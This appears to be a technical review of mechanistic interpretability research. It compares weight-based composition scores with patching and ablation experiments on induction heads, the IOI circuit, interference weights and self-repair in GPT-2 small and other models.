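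This is the strongest agreement between the methods on induction in GPT-2 small. The composition score uses no prompts and the patching experiment uses no weight scores, yet both identify the same writer. They agree less on the other writers. The projection kernel adds L5H6 as a source for induction heads, while patching adds L2H2. Part of this difference may come from the choice of readers, because L5H6 can't write to induction heads in its own layer.

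The patching result also doesn't show how much L4H11 matters to each induction head, or to copying in other text. Wang and colleagues patched the induction heads as a group and measured the effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John", which depends on two further groups of heads. The weights don't show the nature of the channel either, because Merullo and colleagues found no single dominant component between L4H11 and L5H5.

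### Ablating a community found in the weights

Wang tested the map of GPT-2 small on a larger scale by grouping heads into communities based on their selected connections and then removing a whole community. The Louvain algorithm looks for sets of heads that have more connections with one another than would be expected from each head's total number of connections. It divided 133 of the 144 heads into five communities. One of these, with 30 heads, contains L4H11 and all five induction heads. The induction heads stayed together in all ten runs with different random seeds.

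To measure copying, Wang fed the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The first block is unpredictable, while the second can be predicted by copying. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second:

$$G = \bar{\ell}_{\text{first}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{second}}$$

In the intact model, $G$ is 12.40 nats (loss measured with natural logarithms). Wang then replaced the output of each head in a set with that head's average output over all positions and prompts. Wang compared the resulting damage with the damage from doing the same to five random sets, each with as many heads in each layer as the original set.

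| Heads removed | Number | Gain lost | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the community stopped the copying. The loss on the second block rose from 0.21 to 11.76, close to the loss on the first block, which hardly changed. The damage extended beyond copying, since the loss on ordinary text also rose by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 from removing only the five induction heads.

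The contrast between 94.7% and 1.9% makes the map look somewhat better than it is. The community contains five heads that alone account for 60.8% of the gain, so removing any group built around them would reduce the gain much more than removing typical random heads. The other 25 heads are a fairer test, because the weights determined their membership. Removing them eliminated 72.9% of the gain, while removing any of their random sets eliminated at most 3.5%.

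L4H11 is responsible for much of that 72.9% drop, even though removing it alone caused a drop of only 1.9%. Removing the other 24 heads caused a 13.5% drop, which is within the range of their random sets. Removing L4H11 as well increased the drop by a further 59 percentage points. This suggests that L4H11 and some of the 24 can compensate for each other's removal. However, Wang did not test L4H11 together with 24 random heads, so we can't tell how much the choice of those 24 matters.

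Wang removed whole heads, so the experiment supports the grouping but does not confirm any single connection within it. Wang chose this community because its function was already known. Wang did not remove the other four communities, so it is unclear whether communities in the weights generally correspond to abilities.

### The missing test of single connections

No published study appears to have cut the connection from L4H11 to the keys of one induction head while leaving L4H11's other connections intact. That experiment would directly test the scores that rank L4H11 first, but it would require care because Wang's results suggest redundancy.

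Suppose an induction head chooses among 128 positions, and three writers each add 4 to the attention score of the correct one. All other scores are zero. The attention on the correct position is then

$$A = \frac{e^{4n}}{e^{4n} + 127}$$

where $n$ is the number of writers still connected. With all three, $A$ is 0.999. Cutting one connection lowers it only to 0.96, cutting two lowers it to 0.30, and cutting all three leaves 0.008. The three connections are equally strong, but a researcher who cut them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters.

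A small effect from cutting L4H11's connection to L5H5 would not show that the composition score was wrong, because other heads may supply the same information. A better experiment would cut the connection both in the intact model and after removing the other likely sources. It would also measure L5H5's attention directly, since other induction heads could compensate for a loss in its copying. Repeating this for many earlier heads would show whether higher scores correlate with larger effects, which the existing results on L4H11 cannot show.

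### Larger models

Wang repeated the community ablation in five other models, each time removing the community that contained most or all of the five strongest induction heads. The last two columns give the median loss for random sets with the same number of heads per layer and for random sets drawn only from outside the community.

| Model | Community size | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside |
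|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the second block worse than the first.

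The original result replicates cleanly only in GPT-2 medium. Removing the five heads with the clearest induction attention does surprisingly little damage in that model, while removing the community does a great deal, so some important heads could be found from the weights but not from their attention patterns. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads does nearly as much damage as removing the community, which Wang treats as a caveat.

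In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which limits its use for locating a circuit. It makes up more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so the random sets matched by layer had to include 222 community heads. The random sets drawn from outside the community avoid this overlap but come from a different mix of layers.

Wang also used the weights to select directions in the residual stream. For each direction, the method adds up how strongly it couples to all the heads' weight matrices and to the input and output embeddings. From the ten most strongly coupled directions, the method keeps the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about token identity. Deleting those two directions throughout GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of the induction gain, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. It also raised the loss on ordinary text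 by 1.6 nats.

In three Pythia models, including one with 6.9 billion parameters, the same procedure removed 86–96% of the gain. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats, which is severe general damage. For these models, Wang had to estimate the positional information from activations, so the selection did not rely on weights alone. Deleting a direction also affects every component that uses it. The experiment shows that a few widely shared directions matter for copying, but it doesn't test which heads communicate through them.

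*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides causal evidence from other models but no composition scores to compare it with. The study removed the eight or nine heads that attended most selectively to the previous token and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct on artificial induction prompts.

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
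| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

In OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of the ability, and OLMo had almost none to begin with. In both models, some of the removed heads were also ones the study had identified as induction heads, so the damage does not necessarily come from a broken connection between two groups of heads. Pythia 1B has no such overlap, and removing random heads did not reduce its ability. Its result fits the expectation that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but the intact model was right only about one time in 25.

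## Does a strong connection in the weights mean the model uses it?

Nearly half of the candidate connections between heads in GPT-2 small score above chance, so some high-scoring connections probably have no effect on what the model does. The best-documented possible example is the connection from L8H3 to L9H9, one of the name mover heads in the IOI circuit.

### The strongest writer into L9H9

Merullo and colleagues expected that heads other than the S-inhibition heads also influence where L9H9 attends. To find them, they computed the decomposed composition score between L9H9's QK matrix and each component of every earlier head. A component that reads along $b$, writes along $a$ and has singular value $s$ is the matrix $s\,a\,b^\top$. For Q-composition its score simplifies to

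$$C = \frac{\lVert (W_{QK}^{r})^\top a\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{r}\rVert_F}$$

The singular value and the reading direction both cancel out of the score, so it measures how well L9H9 can read what the component writes, but not how often the component writes anything.

Four heads that earlier work had not linked to copying stood out: L6H1, L6H2, L6H7 and L8H3. L8H3 had a stronger connection to L9H9 than any other head, including the S-inhibition heads. This connection comes from the component with L8H3's highest singular value, so it is a major part of what the head can write.

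Merullo and colleagues then deleted that component from L8H3's weights and ran the model on IOI prompts. L9H9's inhibition score, which normally averages about 0.7, fell by less than 0.01. Deleting the top component of an S-inhibition head generally lowers the score by 7–14%, although deleting L7H3's has little effect.

A null result can come from a faulty experiment. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), an audit of single-head ablation in GPT-2 small, sets three conditions for interpreting a positive or null result. The intervention must remove what the researcher thinks it removes. The metric must be continuous and not already at its limit. The experiment must also include matched controls on data not used to choose the head. One natural way to code an ablation fails the first condition because it zeroes activations after the layer has already mixed its heads'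 outputs.

The L8H3 experiment meets these standards fairly well. Merullo and colleagues edited the head's own OV matrix, used a continuous score that could rise or fall, and chose L8H3 from its weights without looking at its effect on IOI. The same edit to other heads produced clear effects. L8H3 and L9H9 are also in adjacent layers, so no head between them could compensate for the deletion. Path patching by Wang and colleagues also supports the result. They tested every earlier head's path to the name movers' queries, and L8H3 was not among the four heads they reported.

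L9H9 responds to signals sent along the channel. When Merullo and colleagues replaced L8H3's output with multiples of the component's writing direction, the inhibition score changed, though the replacement didn't steer attention towards the first or the second name, as S-inhibition heads do. So the weights correctly show a channel that can carry influence, but on IOI prompts L8H3 doesn't use it in a way that affects the choice between the two names.

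### The search for another use

Merullo and colleagues next looked at passages of ordinary web text where L8H3 puts at least half of its attention on one token. The head often attended to a word that could plausibly come next. For example, in a passage about negotiating with David that includes the words "to give him some money and to allow", it attended from "allow" back to "him".

L8H3 does not seem to copy such words itself. Merullo and colleagues used a test from the IOI work that converts a head's output into a prediction and checks whether the top token is the one the head attended to. L9H9 passed every time and L8H3 never did. The researchers proposed that L8H3 instead identifies relevant words and signals L9H9 to copy them.

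They tested the first half of this idea with 84 pairs of verbs and nouns. Each prompt mentions a noun and then uses a verb that suits it, as in "I see the pork. I am eating". A matched prompt uses a verb that doesn't suit the noun, as in "I see the pork. I am drinking". L8H3 put about 35% of its attention on nouns that suited the verb and about 5% on nouns that didn't.

That is a large difference, and the test may understate it. The test counted any noun missing from a verb's short list as unsuitable, and the list for "write" omits "book" and "song". But the experiment covers only nine verbs, and it measures only where L8H3 attends, so the result would have been the same if L9H9 made no use of L8H3's output.

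To test the second half of the idea, Merullo and colleagues took passages where L8H3 is strongly active and added −1,000 times the component's writing direction to the residual stream. (The minus sign is arbitrary, because singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction.) L9H9's average attention to the word that L8H3 attends to rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect was inconsistent across passages.

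This is weak evidence, because the multiple is ten times the largest they used when steering the S-inhibition heads in a list-recall task, and they report no comparison with a random direction of the same length. They suggest that the inconsistency arises because the two heads may need to attend to different parts of a phrase. L8H3 attends to the last word of "the corridor", whereas L9H9 would have to attend to "the" to start copying the phrase. This explanation is plausible but untested. They say that some interaction of this kind probably takes place, but that they can't draw strong conclusions.

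A more direct experiment would be to delete the component on these same passages and see whether L9H9's attention changes. This would show whether L8H3 normally supplies a signal to L9H9, while steering shows only how L9H9 responds to one that the researchers supply.

### Three explanations for an unused connection

The component's contribution to L9H9's attention score is

$$t_{ij} = \tfrac18\; s\,(b^\top u_i)\,(a^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, x_j)$$

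where $u_i$ is what L8H3 takes in at the current position and $x_j$ is the stream vector at a position that L9H9 may attend to. The composition score covers only the match between $a$ and $W_{QK}^{r}$. The two vectors depend on the text, and they leave room for three explanations of a high score with no effect on IOI.

**The connection serves another task.** The contribution may be large and useful on other kinds of text. If L8H3 signals that a word is a plausible continuation, we should expect a null result on IOI, because "Mary" and "John" are both plausible recipients of a drink. A signal that raises L9H9's attention score equally for both names would barely affect the difference between them.

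**The direction is never active on real text.** Perhaps nothing in L8H3's input lies along $b$, so the component writes nothing. Or the component writes something, but the last factor is the same for every position, so softmax cancels the contribution.

**A strong connection can be a by-product of crowding.** The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has signals to send through it, so different signals have to share directions. L8H3 may write a signal along $a$ that some other component reads, while L9H9 reads along $a$ to pick up a signal from a different component.

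The last two explanations overlap, since crowding could also produce a connection that is never active. Measurements on a large sample of ordinary text could still separate the main cases:

| Explanation | Contribution to the reader's attention scores | Change in loss when the connection is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Another task | Large on some texts, and different between positions | Rises on those texts |
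| Inactive direction | Near zero, or equal at all positions | None |
| Active by-product of crowding | Sometimes large | None on average, or a fall |

Computing the contribution takes only a normal run, and Franco and colleagues use a similar method to find the signals a head receives on each prompt. Measuring the change in loss requires intervening on this connection alone. Deleting the component from L8H3's weights, as Merullo and colleagues did, would also remove it for every other reader, so a rise in loss would not show that the connection to L9H9 was responsible.

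The inactive-direction explanation looks the least likely for L8H3, because the head attends strongly to particular words in web text and this is the head's largest component. The steering result slightly favours the other-task explanation over crowding, but neither can be ruled out without a deletion experiment on general text.

Some components turn out to have a clear function when researchers look beyond the original task. L10H7 is one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined this head on web text and found that it attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict and makes that token less likely. The study then deleted everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, and concluded that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's behaviour on that text. It also measured L10H7's effect on the loss separately for its direct path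 to the output and its indirect paths through later components. A similar analysis of L8H3 would isolate its path to L9H9.

### Interference weights in a one-layer model

The clearest evidence that crowding produces useless connections comes from a much smaller model, and a simple example shows why crowding should have this effect. Suppose a model needs to connect three inputs to three outputs, each to its own partner, through a two-dimensional space. If it spaces the three directions evenly, they are 120° apart. Each input then reaches its partner with strength 1 and the other two outputs with strength −0.5, since cos 120° = −0.5. The model has no use for these six extra connections, but it can't set them to zero without disturbing the three it needs.

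Researchers call such connections interference weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic define them as connections between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no layer normalization, so that every path through the residual stream is an exact product of matrices. They also trained a transcoder, a network that replaces the MLP's neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features.

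Multiplying out the matrices gave 331 million virtual weights, each connecting two of the model's tokens, positions, features or outputs. These weights can't all be independent. For example, the 16.8 million virtual weights that directly connect 4,096 input tokens to 4,096 output tokens come from two matrices with only 2.1 million parameters in total.

For example, when "ACETYLCHOLINE" is split into tokens, "IN" comes just before the final "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

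We can show that this weight is harmful. Let $w$ be its size and $p$ the probability that the model gives to "utions" after "IN". Removing the weight lowers the logit of "utions" by $w$ and leaves every other logit alone. Since "utions" is never the right answer here, the loss changes by

$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-w})\big)$$

which is negative for any positive $w$. Removing the weight therefore improves the prediction every time. The improvement is tiny, however, because other paths through the model already keep $p$ low. When $p$ is small, the loss can fall by at most about $p$, so training had very little reason to remove the weight.

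Turner and colleagues score every virtual weight for effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's output distribution changes without it. For a weight into output $j$ this is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ here is the activity of the weight's source, not a singular value. A large weight can score close to zero if its output is never plausible while its source is active. The connection to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness instead of size, the top weights from "IN" all lead to plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

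They also measure helpfulness, the average rise in loss from removing a weight. This is the more direct test, but it takes a lot of compute because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. They estimate it for a sample of weights, using a billion tokens of text.

The size of a weight isn't a reliable guide to whether it is helpful, because helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Some large weights are very helpful. For example, one feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Effectiveness is a better guide, since the most effective weights are almost all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

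Many virtual weights are unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, from about 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, which Turner and colleagues round to 0.1. Removing the same share chosen by size raised the loss much more. Still, the helpful weights are too numerous to form a small circuit. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, most of them very slightly.

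A toy model gives some further support, because researchers know which connections it should have. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) recreates a toy model of interference by Olah and colleagues and tests several ways of ranking its virtual weights. Keeping only the top weights from one ranking gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the discarded weights were harmful. A different ranking was best at identifying the connections the model was supposed to learn, so even in a model this simple, being useful for prediction is not quite the same as belonging to the intended circuit.

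### From tokens and features to pairs of heads

Applying these findings to pairs of heads is an inference, because Turner and colleagues measured connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs. Their one-layer model has no head-to-head connections, since a head can only read the output of heads in earlier layers.

The same cause of interference applies to heads in GPT-2 small, which also communicate through a shared space too small to give each of them its own directions. If training leaves a large useless weight from "IN" to "utions" in place because it does so little harm, it should also leave a useless channel between two heads, provided the channel usually carries little signal or other components outweigh it.

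Turner and colleagues' 70% is a share of individual virtual weights, so we can't conclude from it that the model could do without 70% of its head pairs. A composition score pools everything that can pass between two heads, and a single pair may contain both useful and useless connections.

Crowding also has to explain why L8H3's score is so high. If heads shared the residual stream at random, their overlap would be near chance, but the score of L8H3's top component is far higher than those of its other components. If this connection is a by-product, L8H3 and L9H9 must use the same direction for separate reasons. That is possible, since many heads in GPT-2 small read and write along common directions. We can test this explanation by checking whether L8H3's component has another reader that depends on it and whether L9H9 has another writer along the same direction, as both should be true if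 the explanation is right.

Evidence from a large model is consistent with unused channels but doesn't establish their cause. Turner and colleagues recall earlier work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together. The researchers suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

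### The reply from the weights side

L8H3's score may not be an error, since a connection with no effect on IOI prompts may matter in other text. Even a test on general text can miss a rare function. If a connection matters in one passage out of 10,000, a researcher who tests 1,000 random passages has about a 90% chance of finding none where it matters, since $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$. Even if the sample includes one, its effect will almost disappear in an average over all 1,000. A better way to search is to look at the passages where the writing head's signal is strongest, as Merullo and colleagues did for L8H3.

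Wang also claims less for the whole-model map than the objection requires, presenting it only as a chart of potential channels. By that standard, L8H3's score is correct, because L9H9 responds to the direction that L8H3 writes along.

Under this defence, a high score means only that a channel exists, so no null result on any text can count against it, and the score no longer predicts what the model does. To use scores as predictions, we need to know how often the model uses the connection between a high-scoring pair of heads.

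Wang's closest evidence on this question is about MLP neurons. In 2,066 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small, the direction one neuron writes along and the direction the other reads along have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. On natural text, the activations of these pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. So these connections are not dormant, at least in the sense that the two neurons tend to vary together.

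That result may not extend to heads. A cosine of 0.5 is about 14 times the typical chance value for neurons, a much stricter threshold than the roughly three standard deviations used to select the map's connections between heads. A correlation also doesn't show that one neuron drives the other, or that the model benefits if it does. For heads, Wang's ablations covered only the induction community.

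### Testing a random sample

No published study appears to have tested a random sample of high-scoring head pairs on general text. The existing cases can't substitute for such a sample, because researchers chose the induction connections already knowing that they mattered, and chose L8H3 for its extreme score.

Such a study would be feasible in GPT-2 small. A researcher could randomly draw 100 of the 1,051 head-to-head connections that Wang's map selects, and match each with an ordinary-scoring connection of the same kind that spans the same number of layers. For each connection, the researcher would replace what the writing head sends to the reading head with its average, then record the change in the reading head's attention or output and in the model's loss. A sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share of selected connections that matter to within about ten percentage points.

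The study needs to compare high-scoring connections with ordinary pairs. Finding that 40% of high-scoring connections had an effect would be impressive if only 5% of ordinary pairs did, but poor if 35% did. The passages should include some where the writer's signal to the reader is unusually strong, so that rare functions are more likely to appear. The study should also record whether removing a connection raises or lowers the loss, because a connection can affect the model's predictions and still be interference if it makes them worse.

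## Can interventions serve as the standard for judging weight scores?

The comparisons so far have treated the result of an intervention as the correct answer and the weight score as a prediction of it. This is fair only if the intervention gives the right answer, and it may be wrong even for a head that reads from only two inputs.

Suppose a reader outputs the larger of two inputs, $r = \max(a, b)$, and both inputs equal 1 on some prompt. Setting just one input to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Raising either input to 2 would raise the output to 2, so both connections work. High weight scores for both would therefore be correct, and the null results from removing one input at a time would be misleading.

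Write $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ for the effects of removing each input alone, and $\delta_{ab}$ for the effect of removing both. The interaction between them is

$$I_{ab} = \delta_{ab} - \delta_a - \delta_b$$

which here is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris recommend a cheap check of this kind: remove a group of heads together, then compare the damage with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. If the two match, either the heads don't interact or their interactions cancel out. Anyone who skips the check, they point out, is assuming that the interactions are zero.

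Removing two groups of heads together can also do less damage than the sum of removing each separately. This suggests that the groups form a chain, since breaking a chain in two places does little more damage than breaking it in one. Wang found this pattern in all four models where the five induction heads matter on their own. In GPT-2 small, the losses from removing those heads and from removing the rest of their community add up to 134% of the gain from copying, but removing the whole community at once loses only 95%.

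### Backups in the IOI circuit

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the IOI circuit, eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over much of the copying. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. This kind of compensation is generally called self-repair.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) measured how much the backup heads hide the name movers' role. They zeroed heads in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and recorded how far the logit difference fell from its normal value of 2.57.

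| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together reduces the logit difference by about half, but the effects of removing each head separately add up to only about a quarter. The name movers and the backups can substitute for each other, much like the two inputs in the example.

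To find backups, Gong and colleagues look for heads that become important only after others are gone. For each candidate head $u$ they take two measurements: the change in the output when they remove $u$ from the intact model, and the change when they remove it from a model that already lacks the name movers, $S$. The score is the difference between the two:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

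$\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared size of the change in the model's logits, weighted so that changes to implausible tokens count for little. With this score, a known backup outranked another head 94.1% of the time. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model gave 60.3%, and the best gradient-based score from the intact model gave 66.5%. But only four of the eight known backups appear in the top eight under $\mathcal{E}$.

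The known labels favour this method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues also found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to pick a second set of five backups, choosing heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it but contribute little to the answer. The method ranked these even more reliably, at 98.3%.

They also checked that the selected heads do the repairing. After removing the name movers, they held the top eight heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But the known backups do only part of the repair. When the name movers are removed, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rises by 1.11, and that of the remaining 133 heads rises by 1.17. The negative name movers probably account for some of the rise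 among the remaining heads, because they suppress the answer less when the name movers are missing.

Outside IOI, the evidence is weaker. Across four groups of heads, the score's rank correlation with a direct measure of repair averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the method found heads that mattered more to induction than random heads did, but a gradient method that never removes the primary heads did about as well on average.

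Self-repair matters most when weight scores are graded by an intervention's effect on the model's answer. The backup head L10H6 already attends to the right name in the intact model, with an attention weight of 0.29, but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21. Suppose the weights show a strong connection from an S-inhibition head to L10H6's queries. Cutting that connection might change L10H6's attention a lot, but it would barely affect the answer while the name movers still work. That small effect on the answer would not be evidence against the weight score.

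### Could weight scores nominate the backups?

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so removing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the sets grow. The weights could plausibly provide a useful shortlist, because a backup name mover has to receive the S-inhibition signal in its queries and copy names through its OV matrix, and both properties leave traces in the weights. One could use the projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues to look for heads whose query subspaces overlap with the S-inhibition heads' outputs as much as the name movers' do. Gong and colleagues list the kernel among their comparison methods but report no result for it.

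The closest evidence comes from a different task. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured the contribution to the verdict of each of 81 later units, mostly single neurons or directions within heads and MLPs.

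For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a straight line:

$$E_r = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neurons carry no signal about truth, and −1 when they carry the opposite signal. In 52 units $\gamma_r$ was negative, so their support for the verdict grew as the core signal faded. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units already have an influence in the intact model, which an ablation reveals rather than switches on. The IOI backups seem to behave similarly. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose by nearly the same amount each time.

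The weights partly predicted the strength of this coupling. Ahmad and colleagues computed the cosine between the direction a core neuron writes along and the directions a later unit reads along, then compared it with the cosines for random readers in the same layer. Its rank correlation with the size of $\gamma_r$ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models.

This supports using weights to draw up a shortlist, but not to identify backups. The statistic has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a unit that compensates for the core from one that passes on the core's signal. The statistic also correlated about equally well with how much a unit contributes in the intact model. The researchers had already restricted the 81 units to those whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the result may not hold for a search through all of a model's heads.

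### Effects that an intervention creates

An intervention can also produce an effect that has no counterpart in a normal run. Zeroing is the simplest case. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about truth. Setting the activation to zero looks like removing the signal, but zero lies on the "false" side of the midpoint, four times as far out as a real false statement. If $a$ is the normal activation, $m$ the midpoint and $v$ the replacement, the resulting signal strength in Ahmad and colleagues' units is

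$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

With $v = 0$, this is −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one, so the researcher has given both statements an exaggerated signal of falsehood. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced set of statements avoids the problem on average, but not for every pair. If a pair's two activations are close together, $\lambda$ can be large even when the average is near their midpoint.

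Patching part of an activation raises another problem. In Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the key case is a direction made of two unrelated parts. One part differs between prompts but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but normally stays the same. Let the first coordinate be the disconnected part and the second the dormant part, with activations (4, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B. Patching from A into B along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

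$$(0,0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (2, 2)$$

The second coordinate is now 2, although it is 0 on both prompts. The output changes as it would if the patched direction encoded the feature, but the change comes through a path that carries nothing in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues report such a case in IOI, where a direction in an MLP layer appeared to encode the names' positions although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They call this an interpretability illusion and argue that it is less likely in the residual stream, where they found a direction for position that survived further tests.

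Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They show that the test for illusions also labels as illusory a direction that both sides consider genuine. The test keeps only the part of a direction that the output weights use, and counts the direction as illusory if patching that part alone has much less effect than patching the whole direction. In their example, a toy network copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and their weights to the output are 0, 2 and 1, so the third unit carries the signal. For the third unit's direction, the part that the test keeps is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the input is 1, patching in the third unit's value from an input of 5 changes the output to 5, but patching along this part alone raises it only to 1.8.

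Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in IOI. Patching the MLP directions made the model choose the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. In the fact-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could simply force one answer.

The reply shows that the test is too strict and that the MLP effect in IOI is small. The difficulty remains for anyone who wants to know what happens in a normal run, because in the two-coordinate example the coordinate that drives the output never varies. A later paper, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), tries to avoid this problem by patching in the residual stream and choosing subspaces for their independence from one another rather than for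 their effect on the output.

Path patching replaces everything one head sends with a value that the head really produced, so it does not split an activation in this way, but tests of single directions do. Merullo and colleagues' finding that L9H9 responds when they steer along L8H3's writing direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that connection. Weight scores can also indicate a connection that the model never uses, because a dormant path is present in the weights too.

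### Faulty ablations

Some disagreements come from errors in the code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found an existing implementation that mistakenly applied zeroing after the layer had mixed its heads. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the results of this faulty ablation had a correlation of 0.057 with those of a correct one, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

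The metric can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5% of the time and solved none of the arithmetic problems, so damage might not lower accuracy on the first task and could not lower it on the second. The log-probability of the right answer varied on both. Wu and colleagues' IOI results may include another example. Patching a direction in any single head of layer 8 never made the model choose the other name, while patching one in the layer's whole attention output did so about 48% of the time. Patching single heads may still have shifted the logits, but a measure that counts only changed answers would not show it.

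Even a correct ablation with a sensitive metric can be a poor standard. The five heads whose removal most harmed copying in the audit were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. On prompts not used to choose them, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But the list omits all five induction heads that Wang identified in the same model, as well as L4H11. Grading K-composition scores against this ranking would therefore count their clearest success as a failure.

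The audit found only weak evidence that its five heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274). It therefore does not claim that these heads perform induction. Early heads probably supply information that many tasks need, while the induction heads can replace one another.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Interventions may find more than one circuit for the same task, which would leave no single reference for grading weight scores. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for a small set of edges that could perform IOI with every other edge set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges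 in either. A set of 20 such circuits had only 11 edges in common.

Chen and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their claim that such circuits are all active in the normal model, unlike backups that take over only after damage. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. So the second circuit can do the task when almost everything else is set to zero, but not alongside the rest of the model. The search may be finding sets of edges that work under ablation, whether or not they work that way normally.

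The result also depends on the criterion for accepting a circuit. With another search method, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. The stricter criterion leaves fewer alternative circuits, but still more than one.

The same paper shows that single removals can fail for edges as well as heads. Three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP and the values of L10H7 to the output. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Cutting a chain once should already stop whatever passes along it, so simple redundancy doesn't explain this result. The extra damage from the second cut must travel through other connections of the same components. The first cut could also have greatly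 reduced the logit difference while leaving accuracy near 100%.

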